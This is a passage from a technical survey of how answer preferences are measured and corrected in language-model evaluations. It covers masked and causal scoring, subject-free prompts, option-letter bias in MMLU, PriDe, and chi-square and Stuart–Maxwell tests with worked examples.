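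None of these rules deals with wordings missing from the list. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, warn that the number of available synonyms can affect sentence scores. For example, a model might put much of its probability for a place in Peru on "Latin America", which is not one of the six options. "South America" would then score lower than the model's knowledge of the place would suggest.

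### Comparing masked and causal models

The chart by Ploner and colleagues puts RoBERTa-base next to two causal models, but the bar heights are not directly comparable across models because softmax favours the top answer more strongly when the scores are on a larger scale. Doubling all the gaps between log-likelihoods in the three-subject example would leave the top answers unchanged but raise the soft TVD from 0.117 to 0.216.

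Pseudo-log-likelihoods tend to have larger gaps, and a simplified case shows why. Imagine a sentence that consists only of a place and a continent, and compare two continents for the same place. A causal model's odds between them depend on how common each continent is in general and on how strongly the place points to one or the other. A masked model's pseudo-log-likelihood has one term for predicting the continent from the place and another for predicting the place from the continent. The link between them therefore counts twice:

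causal odds = popularity ratio × evidence ratio

pseudo-likelihood odds = popularity ratio × (evidence ratio)²

Suppose Europe is twice as common as Asia, and the place is three times as likely to occur with Asia as with Europe. The causal odds are 3 to 2 in favour of Asia, a share of 60%, while the pseudo-likelihood odds are 9 to 2, a share of 82%. Both models could have learned the same facts from the same text, but the masked model would look more confident, and its score would give the evidence from the place more weight relative to how common the continent is.

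Longer sentences don't follow this formula exactly, and a real masked model's predictions for different blanks can also be inconsistent with each other. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) explains this by counting. With a vocabulary of ten words, there are 100 possible two-word sentences, so 99 numbers are enough to fix all their probabilities. A causal model supplies exactly 99, with nine for the first word and nine for the second word after each of the ten possible first words. A masked model supplies nine for each of ten contexts in both positions, or 180 in total, and these aren't constrained to be consistent.

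*Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) measured the disagreement. The test picks two positions in a text and two possible words for each, which gives four versions. It then goes through all four and back to the first, changing one word at a time, and adds up the changes in log-probability. The total is zero for a consistent model, and for GPT-2 it is zero by construction. For five masked models, the average discrepancy was between 0.64 and 0.80, or roughly a factor of two in the odds.

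Kissling and colleagues compared masked and causal models with similar accuracy on BEAR, which gives direct evidence of the difference in sharpness. RoBERTa-base, a masked model, got 16.0% of the questions right, and the smallest OPT model, a causal one, got 15.6%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.482 for RoBERTa-base and 0.299 for OPT. If both models were overconfident throughout, RoBERTa-base gave its top answer an average share of about 64% and OPT about 46%. Kissling and colleagues think the main reason for the difference is that masked models have no well-defined sentence probability.

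Causal models also have this problem, especially when there are few options. With five answer options, a larger version of GPT-2 got 49% of questions right and had a gap of 0.33. For many models, the gap changed little once there were 15 to 20 options, so a set of six continents is rather small for treating softmax shares as literal probabilities.

BEAR's scoring may also overrate two-word names. When it scores one token of a word, it masks the word's later tokens. Kauf and Ivanova devised this rule because the original pseudo-log-likelihood overrated words that split into several tokens. With their rule, longer sentences had lower scores on average, as they should, and the scores agreed better with GPT-2's. But the rule masks later tokens only within the same word, so a masked model predicting "South" in "South America" still has "America" as context.

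Suppose a causal model assigns "South" a probability of 0.05 after "is located in", and "America" a probability of 0.9 after "South". The probability of "South America" is then 0.045. If a masked model assigns "South" a probability of 0.5 because "America" is in its input, and "America" the same 0.9, the product is 0.45, ten times as high. One-word names such as "Europe" are not inflated in this way. This might contribute to RoBERTa-base's bias towards South America, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the model is also biased towards Antarctica, and the same inflation would apply to North America.

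Counts of top answers are safer than average shares for comparing masked and causal models, because they don't depend on the overall scale of the scores. Two-word names can still have an advantage in these counts. To compare average shares, one could first rescale each model's scores so that its average confidence matches its accuracy on separate questions. Without that step, a taller bar for RoBERTa-base than for GPT-2 could reflect a stronger bias or just higher overall confidence.

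## Questions with the subject removed: preference measured without facts

Averaging a model's answers over real places mixes its general preferences with what it knows about each place. To isolate the preferences, researchers can replace the subject of a template such as "Uganda is located in ___" with a generic expression such as "it" or "the region", or with a placeholder such as "N/A" or the mask token that BERT uses for a blank. The model's distribution over the answers is its *subject-free preference* for that template. This method needs neither an answer key nor a balanced answer set. But it measures something different from answer-frequency bias, and the two measures can rank models in opposite orders.

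### Mistral and GPT-2 with generic subjects

Ploner and colleagues repeated their continent experiment with six hand-picked generic subjects. The models leaned towards the same continents as before, but Mistral-7B looked more biased than GPT-2, the reverse of the result for real places.

Their explanation is that Mistral knows enough about individual places to overcome its preference for Europe, while GPT-2 is less able to do so. A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose that naming a place multiplies the weight of the correct continent by some factor, after which the shares are rescaled to add up to one:

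share with a subject ∝ subject-free share × evidence from the subject

Here are two imaginary models, tested on a balanced set of places:

| | Model with more knowledge | Model with less knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Europe's share without a subject | 50% | 30% |
| Each other continent's share without a subject | 10% | 14% |
| Factor for the correct continent | 100 | 3 |
| Europe's average share over real places | 20.3% | 28.9% |
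| TVD from uniform without a subject | 0.333 | 0.133 |
| TVD from uniform over real places | 0.037 | 0.122 |

For a place in Asia, the first model's weights are 0.5 for Europe, 0.1 × 100 = 10 for Asia and 0.1 for each of the other four continents. Europe's share is therefore 0.5/10.9, or 4.6%. The second model starts with a much weaker preference for Europe but gives it 23.4% for the same place, because its evidence for Asia is weak.

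The experiment fits this account but doesn't test it. One test would be to check whether Mistral's few errors are mostly obscure places that it wrongly assigns to Europe.

Mistral's stronger preference could also reflect what it has learned. "The region" might be any region that people write about. If most regions in the training text are in Europe, a model that has learned the frequencies well should favour Europe when the question gives no other information. Whether that counts as bias depends on the choice of reference distribution.

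### Prompt bias and object bias

Xu and colleagues call the subject-free preference *prompt bias*. They measure it by masking the subject, taking the model's probabilities for a closed list of candidates, and calculating the Jensen–Shannon divergence from a uniform distribution. With the template "[X] is affiliated with the ___ religion", the smaller BERT gives "Christian" a probability of about 90%. It also answers "Christian" when the subject is "Albanians" or "Afghanistan". After Xu and colleagues correct for the bias, the answers change to "Muslim" and "Islam".

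Xu and colleagues averaged the divergence over LAMA's 41 relations. With the BERT models, hand-written and mined templates produced similar levels of bias, and templates tuned by optimisation produced more, up to 0.6. RoBERTa-large stayed between 0.55 and 0.58 with every type of template. These values are hard to interpret because their formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm. For a long list of candidates, the maximum divergence is about 0.69 with natural logarithms and about 1 with base 2, so 0.6 could be close to the maximum or well below it.

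If the smaller BERT always gave the answer it ranks highest when the subject is removed, it would score 5.23% on LAMA with hand-written templates and 16.47% with the most heavily tuned ones. The same strategy never scores more than 1.72% on WIKI-UNI, but only because any fixed answer does badly on a balanced set, however strongly the model prefers it.

Wang and colleagues call the preference *object bias* and measure it with the entropy of the ten highest-scoring answers, so lower values mean more bias. The average entropy is 2.077 for hand-written templates and 1.754 for templates tuned with P-tuning.

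The paper's entropy formula uses base-2 logarithms, but its stated maximum, about 2.305, fits natural logarithms. Ten equally likely answers have an entropy of ln 10 ≈ 2.303 with natural logarithms and log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 with base 2. Anyone who took the formula literally would compare 2.077 with 3.32 and conclude that hand-written templates are heavily biased. With natural logarithms, 2.077 corresponds to about eight equally likely answers and 1.754 to about six. The measure also ignores answers outside the top ten, so a model that strongly favored ten languages over all others, but favored those ten equally, would appear unbiased.

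Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, divide the entropy by its maximum and subtract the result from one, which gives a scale from 0 to 1 for any number of candidates. They average the model's distributions over the placeholders "N/A", an empty string and a question mark. For the relation "instance of", the answer "science" has a share of 52.79% with the template "[Y] contains [X] as one of its elements", but averages 8.30% over the relation's 100 or so templates.

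### Option letters without a question

Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) used a similar control for multiple-choice tests in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, removing the content of both the question and the options. Their control prompt lists four lettered options, each containing only the word "choice", and stops just before the letter of the best one. They avoided an empty prompt because a model could then treat "A" as an article. They also averaged each letter's probability over all 24 orders of the letters, so that a preference for the first position would not look like a preference for A.

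All five models that Moore and colleagues tested strongly favoured A. They then used MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 fields. For each field, they correlated each model's preference for each letter with its accuracy on questions where that letter was correct. The correlation was nearly perfect for GPT-2, Mistral and the 10.7-billion-parameter SOLAR. GPT-2 got almost every question right when the answer was A and almost none otherwise.

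The two Llama models also favoured A in the control prompts, but neither the difference in their accuracy between letters nor the correlation was significant. Their preference for A without a question poorly predicted how they behaved when given one.

The near-perfect correlations are limited evidence because each is based on only four points, one per letter, and the preference for A is much stronger than the others. A coefficient close to one could therefore mostly reflect higher accuracy when A is correct, without showing that the control prompt predicts how the model treats B, C and D. The result also depends on the wording. When Moore and colleagues put each letter into the sentence and measured the probability of the word "best" after it, Mistral's correlation disappeared.

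### How the placeholder affects the answer

A placeholder is unusual text and can itself favour some answers. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, tested this with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. When they used "N/A" to estimate and remove the model's preference in sentiment classification, the corrected model favoured "positive". This suggests that "N/A" reads as slightly negative, so the correction lowered the score for "negative" too much. Using random English words instead of "N/A" avoided the problem.

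The preference measured with random words can depend on where the words come from. On a test that asks whether tweets are hateful, Fei and colleagues found that GPT-J had no preference between "hate" and "neutral" when given random English words, but gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when given random words from the tweets themselves. The estimated TVD from uniform is therefore about zero with English words and 0.45 with words from the tweets, although neither input is a meaningful message. Words from the tweets are more like the real inputs, so they also carry more content.

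Placeholders cause a different problem when a question has two slots, as in tasks that ask whether one text follows from another. If both slots contain "N/A", the texts match exactly, and *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that this pushes models towards the answer "entailment", meaning that the second text follows from the first.

Generic words such as "it" are more natural, but they can change a question's meaning. When Saynova and colleagues put "it" and "the organisation" into templates such as "[X] was founded in", GPT-2 XL mostly completed them with years. Their check therefore found no preference for London, although the model confidently placed the invented "Oasis of Prejudice" there. A closed list of places would have excluded the years. Cao and colleagues found a related effect in BERT-large. Its subject-free distribution correlated above 0.6 with its predictions on WIKI-UNI in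 more than half of the relations, and they attribute the low correlations in the others mainly to subjects that indicate the type of answer needed.

Grammar also limits which answers fit a template. BERT favours "Christian" in "affiliated with the ___ religion", while Saynova and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL answers "Islam" after "affiliated with the religion of", where "Christian" doesn't fit. The two models may well have different preferences about religions, but comparing these templates can't establish that, because the first calls for an adjective and the second for a noun.

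Current chat models can also give no answer to count when a question leaves out its subject. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) included questions that did not name the person or thing they referred to. The models either asked for clarification or answered, and only 27 of the 471 answers stated an assumption or mentioned the gap. A model that replies "Europe" to a question about an unnamed region may therefore have assumed a particular European region. A forced choice between six continents would hide both this assumption and whether the model would otherwise have asked for clarification, so a study of written replies should report requests for clarification separately.

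### When the preference predicts errors

In the simple model above, an error occurs when the language model's preference for a wrong answer outweighs the evidence for the correct one. Subject-free preferences should therefore predict errors best when the language model knows little about the subject.

In *Answer-level Calibration for Free-form Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Kumar (2022) recorded which answer option GPT-2 XL preferred in a neutral context, without the question. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, the model was right 94.3% of the time when the option it already preferred was correct and 26.8% when it wasn't. On a harder set of school science questions, it was right 68.8% of the time when the correct option was its most preferred and 4.7% when it was its least preferred.

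These options are phrases, so a preference among them can contain useful information, unlike a preference for a letter such as A. The preferred option was correct in 65% of the PIQA questions, perhaps because sensible advice is more probable than bad advice even without the question.

Kumar also tested how strongly the preference acts once the question is present, using the score

score = log p(option | question) − g × log p(option | neutral context)

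With g = 1, this subtracts the whole preference, which overcorrected on PIQA. GPT-2 XL's accuracy fell from 70.7% to 60.0%, and the model did better when its less preferred option was correct. Kumar's alternative sets g to one minus the TVD between the model's next-token predictions with and without the question, so it subtracts less when the question changes the predictions more. This raised accuracy slightly, from 70.7% to 71.6%. On CommonsenseQA, another test of everyday knowledge, full subtraction raised accuracy from 37.2% to 47.9%, so the strength of the preference in real questions differs between tests.

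For facts, the link is weaker with hand-written templates. Wang and colleagues compared the rank of the correct answer with and without the subject. With hand-written templates, the correlation was 0.260 overall and 0.258 among questions the model got wrong. With P-tuning, it was 0.432 overall and 0.479 among wrong answers. The preference thus helps explain errors with tuned templates, but a correlation of 0.479 accounts for only about 23% of the variation in rank.

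Xu and colleagues found a clearer effect when they removed WIKI-UNI questions whose correct answer was among the 32 that the model ranked highest for a given template. The smaller BERT's precision with hand-written templates fell from 20.0% to 14.5%. Precision after their correction stayed fairly stable, so the model probably did worse on the remaining questions because it favoured other answers, not just because the questions were harder.

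A model can also give the answer a template favours because it has learned the fact. Saynova and colleagues flagged 355 of GPT-2 XL's 1,209 correct answers as possible results of template preference, because each was among the model's top ten answers when a generic subject replaced the real one. This criterion is loose, especially when few answers are plausible. When they disrupted the model's representation of the subject, the probability of the answer fell less for flagged facts than for the others, as expected if the flagged answers came from the template. The rank correlation between the flag and the size of the fall was −0.41. The flag therefore gives some evidence of how the model reached its answer, but it is unreliable for any single fact.

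For option letters, the method can fail badly. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) used placeholders to estimate the preferences of Llama-3.1-8B and divided them out of its answers. On yes/no questions about everyday situations, the total variation distance (TVD) between its answer distribution and a uniform one fell from 0.305 to 0.025. On MMLU's humanities questions, the TVD rose from 0.125 to 0.534, out of a maximum of 0.75, and accuracy fell by 10 points. The letter preference measured with placeholders clearly differed from the one that affected answers to real questions. The instruction-tuned version of the model had a milder form of the same problem, with the TVD rising from 0.086 to 0.154.

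Preferences estimated from real questions are more promising. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) estimated letter preferences from 5% of the questions in each test, then examined answers to the remaining questions that changed when the options were reordered. These answers leaned towards the preferred letters, with a median similarity of 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Shuffling the letters in the estimated preference reduced the similarity to −0.10.

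At the extreme, the preference determines every answer whatever the question, and even a perfect estimate of the preference can't recover the right answers. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) tested five methods of correcting a preference between two labels, including ones that used placeholders and random words from the task. In nine conditions, the models' scores contained no information about the text to be classified, and all five methods failed in eight of them.

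Researchers also can't use a subject-free test to check a correction based on that same test. If they divide a model's answer shares by its shares for "N/A" and rescale them, the corrected shares for "N/A" are uniform by construction, even if the correction makes answers to real questions more biased. *Beyond Performance* (2024) makes this objection to an earlier measure that used the same placeholder inputs for both the correction and the check. Researchers need real questions with known answers to measure the remaining bias.

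## Option letters in MMLU: testing answer counts against a uniform distribution

Placeholder prompts can give a wrong estimate of which option letters a model will favour in a real test. It is more direct to give the model real questions, with the correct answers spread evenly across the letters, and count how often it picks each letter. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, did this with 1,000 MMLU questions, 250 with the correct answer at each letter. They tested Llama-30B, an early model from Meta, and GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, and averaged the results over ten runs.

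| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Llama-30B's answers | 34.6% | 27.3% | 22.3% | 15.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo's answers | 22.5% | 25.6% | 32.3% | 19.6% |

Llama-30B chose A more often and D less often than a uniform distribution would predict, and GPT-3.5-turbo chose C more often. The total variation distance from uniform is 0.119 for Llama-30B, the sum of its excesses of 9.6 percentage points for A and 2.3 for B, and 0.079 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

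A *chi-square test* checks whether chance could plausibly produce counts this uneven. For each answer, take the gap between the observed count and the expected one, square it and divide by the expected count. Then add up the results:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

For illustration, treat Llama-30B's averages as a single sample of 1,000 answers. The counts are 346, 273, 223 and 158, and the expected count is 250 for each letter:

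χ² = 96²/250 + 23²/250 + 27²/250 + 92²/250 = 36.9 + 2.1 + 2.9 + 33.9 = 75.8

The four counts must add up to a fixed total, so the test has three degrees of freedom. If a model picked letters uniformly and independently, χ² would average 3 and exceed 7.81 in 5% of samples. Under the same assumption, the chance of reaching 75.8 is less than one in a trillion. GPT-3.5-turbo's χ² of 35.6 is also far higher than chance would plausibly produce. The same test works for other letter counts, such as how often models put the correct answer at each letter in questions they write, which is the subject of *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026).

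### Counts and recalls

Zheng and colleagues used these counts only as a first check. Their main measure is based on *recall*, the share of questions with a given correct letter that the model gets right. They calculate the recall for each letter and take the standard deviation, which they call RStd:

RStd = √( (1/k) Σ (recall of letter i − average recall)² )

One reason is that raw counts reflect any skew in the answer key, as with LAMA's Antarctica questions. Recall is less sensitive to this because it divides by the number of questions with each correct letter. (As *One Bias Score, Two Factors* notes, the problem also disappears if researchers present each question in a balanced set of option orders.)

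The other reason is practical. The recall for A indicates how well the model would do if every correct answer were at A, and Zheng and colleagues tested this by moving the correct answers:

| Accuracy on MMLU | Original places | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

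GPT-3.5-turbo is 14 points ahead in the original test, but Llama-30B wins if all the correct answers are at A.

Counts and recalls can disagree when there are more than two options. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right whichever letter is correct, and answers A whenever it misses a question whose answer is B, C or D. Its recalls are equal, so its RStd is zero, but it answers A 45% of the time. Conversely, if the questions whose answer is A are easier than the rest, recall will be higher for A even if the model has no preference for that letter.

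RStd also has a noise floor. With 250 questions per letter and 60% accuracy, each recall has a standard error of 3.1 points, so an unbiased model would have an RStd of about 2.5 points by chance. Llama-30B's 8.5 on MMLU is well above that, but a value of 2 or 3 from a test of this size would be weak evidence of bias.

Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, object to RStd for a different reason. It uses only the original order of each question's options, so it can't show whether the model would change its answer to a particular question if the options moved. The same is true of any measure based on letter counts from a single order, including the chi-square test and the TVD.

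### The letter or its place in the list

A model that favours A might favour the letter itself or whatever comes first. Zheng and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in two ways. They shuffled the letters, so that the options might carry the labels B, D, A and C from top to bottom, and they removed the letters and had the model give the text of its chosen option. The results for GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU were:

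| Labels | RStd | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 5.5 | 67.2% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.8 | 65.8% |
| A to D in shuffled order | 5.1 | 63.9% |
| None | 1.0 | 66.7% |

Shuffling breaks the link between letter and position, but recall remained about as uneven across the four letters. Removing the letters eliminated most of the unevenness. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the main cause is a preference for particular letters. Telling the model that the options were in random order did not help (RStd rose to 6.1), and having it reason step by step before answering reduced RStd only to 4.5.

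The evidence is weaker for other models. Without letters, Llama-30B's RStd fell only from 8.5 to 7.0, and Llama-2-13B's rose from 7.5 to 9.6. Zheng and colleagues also scored the open models differently when they removed the letters, comparing the length-adjusted probabilities of whole options instead of the probabilities of the four letters, so some of the change in RStd could come from the scoring method.

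More recently, Ovcharov (2026) concluded in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* that option bias depends mainly on position and only secondarily on the labels. Ovcharov gave models the four answer options for each question in a Ukrainian examination for judges, but not the questions themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits. It chose the last option 41.5%, 47.7% and 31.0% of the time, respectively, so the labels had more effect there.

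This conflicts with the earlier finding less than it seems to. Ovcharov's labels were always in their usual order, so a model that avoids the first label of any series would give the same result as one that avoids the first position. Shuffling the labels would distinguish the two cases. A preference measured without questions may also differ from the one that affects real answers.

Ovcharov also put the correct option in each place in turn, still without showing the question. If a model's choice didn't depend on what the options said, its accuracy with the correct option in a given place would equal how often it chose that place, so the four accuracies would add up to 100%. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy ranged from 12.2% with the correct option first to 65.0% with it last, and the four accuracies added up to 142.7%. The model therefore had a strong preference for the last place and could also recognise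 some correct options without seeing the question.

Training can make a model prefer certain option letters. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) used a ten-option test with a balanced answer key to compare models after reinforcement learning on questions with different numbers of options. Models trained on two-option questions chose A and B too often, while those trained on ten-option questions chose all the letters nearly equally.

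### How PriDe estimates a letter preference

Zheng and colleagues also developed a correction called PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation". The "prior" is the model's preference among the letters. PriDe does not need to separate the effects of letter and place, because the two always go together in an ordinary question. It assumes that

observed probability of a letter ∝ preference for the letter × belief in the option beside it

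To estimate the preference, PriDe reorders the options so that each one appears once beside each letter. For four options, this takes four orders: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. It then averages the logarithm of each letter's probability over these orders. Because every letter has been beside every option once, the beliefs add the same amount to each letter's average. Softmax cancels this shared amount, leaving only the preference.

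Suppose a model choosing between two options has a letter preference of 60% for A and 40% for B, and assigns 80% to answer X and 20% to answer Y based on content. With X at A, the weights are 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for A and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for B, so A gets 85.7%. With Y at A, the weights are 0.12 and 0.32, so A gets 27.3%. Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities gives their geometric mean, which is √(0.857 × 0.273) = 0.483 for A and √(0.143 × 0.727) = 0.322 for B. The ratio is 60 to 40, which matches the original letter preference. An ordinary average of A's probabilities would give 56.5% instead of 60%.

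PriDe does this for a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and averages the results. For every other question, it divides the model's probabilities by this average preference and rescales them. If the model in the example gives A 55% and B 45% on a new question, dividing by 0.6 and 0.4 and rescaling gives 45% and 55%, so the answer switches to B. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers, and with four options and 5% of the questions, it adds only 15% to the computation for the test.

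On ARC, a test of school science questions, PriDe reduced RStd by 5.6 points on average over 20 models and raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Averaging the probabilities of each option over all four orders for every question reduced RStd by 8.6 points and raised accuracy by 5.7 points, but took four times the computation.

PriDe's weakness is that it applies one preference to all the remaining questions. This worked fairly well for Llama-30B on MMLU, where RStd fell from 8.5 to 3.6, but for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which started with only a mild bias, RStd rose from 4.1 to 5.7. Even a successful correction can have little effect on accuracy. PriDe changed 11.8% of Llama-30B's answers, but 43% of these changes replaced one wrong answer with another and 25% replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

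### Why a balanced key makes the test conservative

The chi-square test assumes that every answer is an independent draw from one distribution. A model that answers better than chance violates this assumption. In a balanced set with 250 correct answers per letter, a perfect model always chooses each letter 250 times, giving a χ² of zero, which independent random draws would almost never produce.

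If a model knows a share κ of the answers and guesses uniformly on the rest, the variance of its letter counts is (1 − κ²) times the variance the test assumes. With four options, a model that knows 60% of the answers has an accuracy of 70%, and its variance is 64% of the assumed value. Its χ² exceeds the 5% threshold of 7.81 in only about 0.7% of samples.

The test is therefore *conservative*: it raises fewer false alarms than its significance level implies, but also misses more real biases. For Llama-30B, with an accuracy of 53%, the actual variance would be only about 14% lower than the test assumes. For a model with 95% accuracy, the test could easily miss a consistent preference for certain letters among the model's few errors.

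This applies when researchers fix the number of correct answers at each letter. If they assign the letters at random instead, the key varies between samples, and even a perfect model's counts vary as much as the test assumes.

### Counting the same question several times

Repeating questions can make a χ² test overstate the evidence of bias. Suppose a model answers 200 questions and its counts are 58, 52, 48 and 42. The χ² is 2.7, and a value at least this high would occur 44% of the time if the model's answers were uniformly distributed. If a researcher asks each question with ten templates and the model's answer to each question never changes, the counts and χ² are ten times as high. Under the test's assumptions, a χ² of at least 27.2 has a probability of about five in a million, although the extra answers contain no new information.

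A model's answers to the same question under different templates agree only partly. If each question is asked with m templates and the average correlation between its answers is ρ, the variance of the answer counts is roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what the χ² test assumes. With ten templates and a correlation of 0.5, χ² is about 5.5 times too large.

Pooling answers from different orders of the same options can make the test too conservative or much too lenient, depending on the mix of questions. If a model keeps choosing the same option in a balanced set of orders, its answers fall equally often on each letter and add no variation to the counts, which makes the test more conservative. If it keeps choosing the same letter, each question counts several times, which makes the test more lenient.

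In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested models that grade texts with a rubric, a list of scores with a description of each. Choosing a score from the list is like answering a multiple-choice question. They presented the five scores in ten orders, so that each score appeared twice in each position, and used a chi-square test to compare the chosen positions with a uniform distribution. When grading news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, with a χ² of 1,692. GPT-OSS-120B's choices were nearly even, but their χ² of 25.2 was still above the 5% significance threshold of 9.49.

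The published results match a sample size of 16,000, which counts all ten judgments of each of the 1,600 items separately. If each item's ten judgments were perfectly correlated, χ² would be ten times too large. Gemma's corrected value would still be very large at 169, but GPT-OSS-120B's would fall to 2.5. The items aren't fully independent either, since they come from only 100 news articles.

A good remedy is to resample whole subjects, an approach known as a cluster bootstrap:

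1. Draw subjects at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set. If the key is balanced, do this separately for the subjects that share each correct answer.
2. For each subject drawn, keep all of its answers from every template and order.
3. Recalculate each answer's share of the predictions.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and use the middle 95% of the results as an interval for each share.

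Ovcharov treats repeated items similarly. The test that moved the correct option to each of four positions produced 1,600 responses per model, but the confidence intervals are based on the 400 items.

The intervals for each option letter's share are a better test of bias than the interval for the total variation distance (TVD). The TVD can't be negative and is almost never exactly zero in a sample, so its interval will nearly always exclude zero, even for an unbiased model.

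### Comparing predictions with the answer key

Another option is to compare the model's answer counts with those in the answer key instead of a uniform distribution. In a table with a row for each correct answer and a column for each predicted one, the row totals show how often each answer is correct and the column totals show how often the model gives it. The *Stuart–Maxwell test* checks whether the two sets of totals are equal. Its name comes from papers by Stuart in 1955 and Maxwell in 1970, according to *Extending the Stuart-Maxwell Test to Account for Ordinal Category Levels* (2021).

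With two answers, it is the same as McNemar's test, as the documentation of statsmodels, a Python library, points out. Let b be the number of times the model wrongly answers A, and c the number of times it wrongly answers B. Then

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The Stuart–Maxwell test uses only the model's errors. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, balanced between A and B, and gets 900 right. In 65 of its 100 errors it chooses A, and in 35 it chooses B, so it answers A 530 times and B 470 times overall. The uniform test gives a χ² of 3.6, just below the 5% threshold of 3.84 for one degree of freedom. The Stuart–Maxwell test gives 30²/100 = 9, with a p-value of about 0.003.

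For k answers, let d be the list of differences between column and row totals for all answers but one. The statistic is

χ² = dᵀ S⁻¹ d

where S is a table of estimated variances and covariances. The diagonal entry for an answer is the number of errors that involve it, either as the correct answer or as the prediction. The entry for a pair of answers is minus the number of times the model confuses them, in either direction. The result has k − 1 degrees of freedom. DescTools' *Stuart-Maxwell Marginal Homogeneity Test* describes the null hypothesis as equal probabilities of mistaking i for j and j for i. That is stricter than equal totals when there are three or more answers, because a model that mistakes A for B, B for C and C for A equally often has equal totals without symmetrical errors.

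The Stuart–Maxwell test isn't always the more sensitive one. It treats the number of correct answers at each letter as random, although a balanced design fixes it. For the model that knows some answers and guesses the rest, the standard deviation of a letter's count over 1,000 four-option questions compares with the two tests' assumptions as follows:

| Accuracy | Actual standard deviation | Assumed by the uniform test | Assumed by Stuart–Maxwell |
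|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (all guesses) | 13.7 | 13.7 | 19.4 |
| 70% | 11.0 | 13.7 | 12.2 |
| 92.5% | 6.0 | 13.7 | 6.1 |

With four options, the uniform test is more sensitive than the Stuart–Maxwell test when accuracy is below 62.5% and less sensitive when it is above. Resampling within each group of questions that share a correct answer estimates the actual variation at any accuracy. The Stuart–Maxwell test also needs independent questions, so it should use one template and one order at a time.

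The choice of reference distribution is especially important for accurate models. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) shuffled the answer options of law school admission questions and used a chi-square test to compare the letters that eight models chose with a uniform distribution. With the options in their original order, GPT-5 answered 98.8% of the larger set of 1,037 questions correctly, missing about 12. If it does as well after shuffling, its letter counts will nearly match those of the shuffled key, so the test will mostly measure how evenly the shuffle spread the correct answers across the letters. All eight models had the same shuffle, so the most accurate ones would tend to pass or fail together.

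Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *CARTE*, avoid this problem. CARTE has 3,132 questions about the regions of France, each with five options, one of which is always "I don't know". Its *option bias index* is the TVD between a model's answers and the actual key. The correct answers are split 21%, 21%, 19%, 20% and 19% over the letters A to E. This is very close to uniform, but using a uniform reference could still change the index by up to two points, which is a lot for the least biased models:

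| Model | Accuracy | Option bias index, in points | Index with one worked example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luciole-23B | 75.6% | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 71.9% | 10.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Claire-Mistral-7B | 48.0% | 34.5 | 4.8 |
| CroissantLLM Chat | 20.8% | 35.5 | 34.7 |

Qwen3.5-9B is more accurate than Llama-3.1-8B but has a much stronger bias. For Claire-Mistral-7B, a single example removed most of the bias and raised accuracy by 10 points, so the question format may have caused much of the problem. CroissantLLM Chat's accuracy was near chance with or without the example.

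An unknown answer key can be a serious problem in small tests. In *PageRecall*, Chauhan (2026) built a system that answers questions about research papers. On 50 multiple-choice questions, it answered A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. Chauhan thought the key was probably close to uniform. If so, χ² is 10.5 (p = 0.015) and the total variation distance is 0.19.

The answer key can't have been uniform. The system got 84% of the questions right, so with a uniform key the TVD could not exceed the error rate of 0.16, but the 22 D answers alone make it at least 0.19. Chauhan then asked each question with three orders of the options and took a majority vote, which raised accuracy to 92% and reduced the D answers to 20. At most four of those 20 were wrong, so D must be correct for at least 16 of the 50 questions. The original system therefore gave at most 6 more D answers than the key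 contained, compared with the 9.5 that a uniform key would imply. Voting changed four answers and corrected all of them, so the order of the options caused some errors, but the chi-square test greatly overstates the evidence for a lean towards D.

### Few questions, many answers and many tests

A sample from an unbiased model is never perfectly even. For N independent, uniform guesses over k answers, the expected TVD is approximately

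0.4 × √((k − 1)/N)

| Answers | Guesses | Expected TVD |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 150 | 0.07 |
| 23 | 150 | 0.15 |

A TVD of 0.15 on the 1,000 MMLU questions would be strong evidence of bias, but random guessing produces the same TVD with 23 answers and 150 questions, a realistic size for a relation in BEAR. Reports of the TVD should therefore include the value expected from chance.

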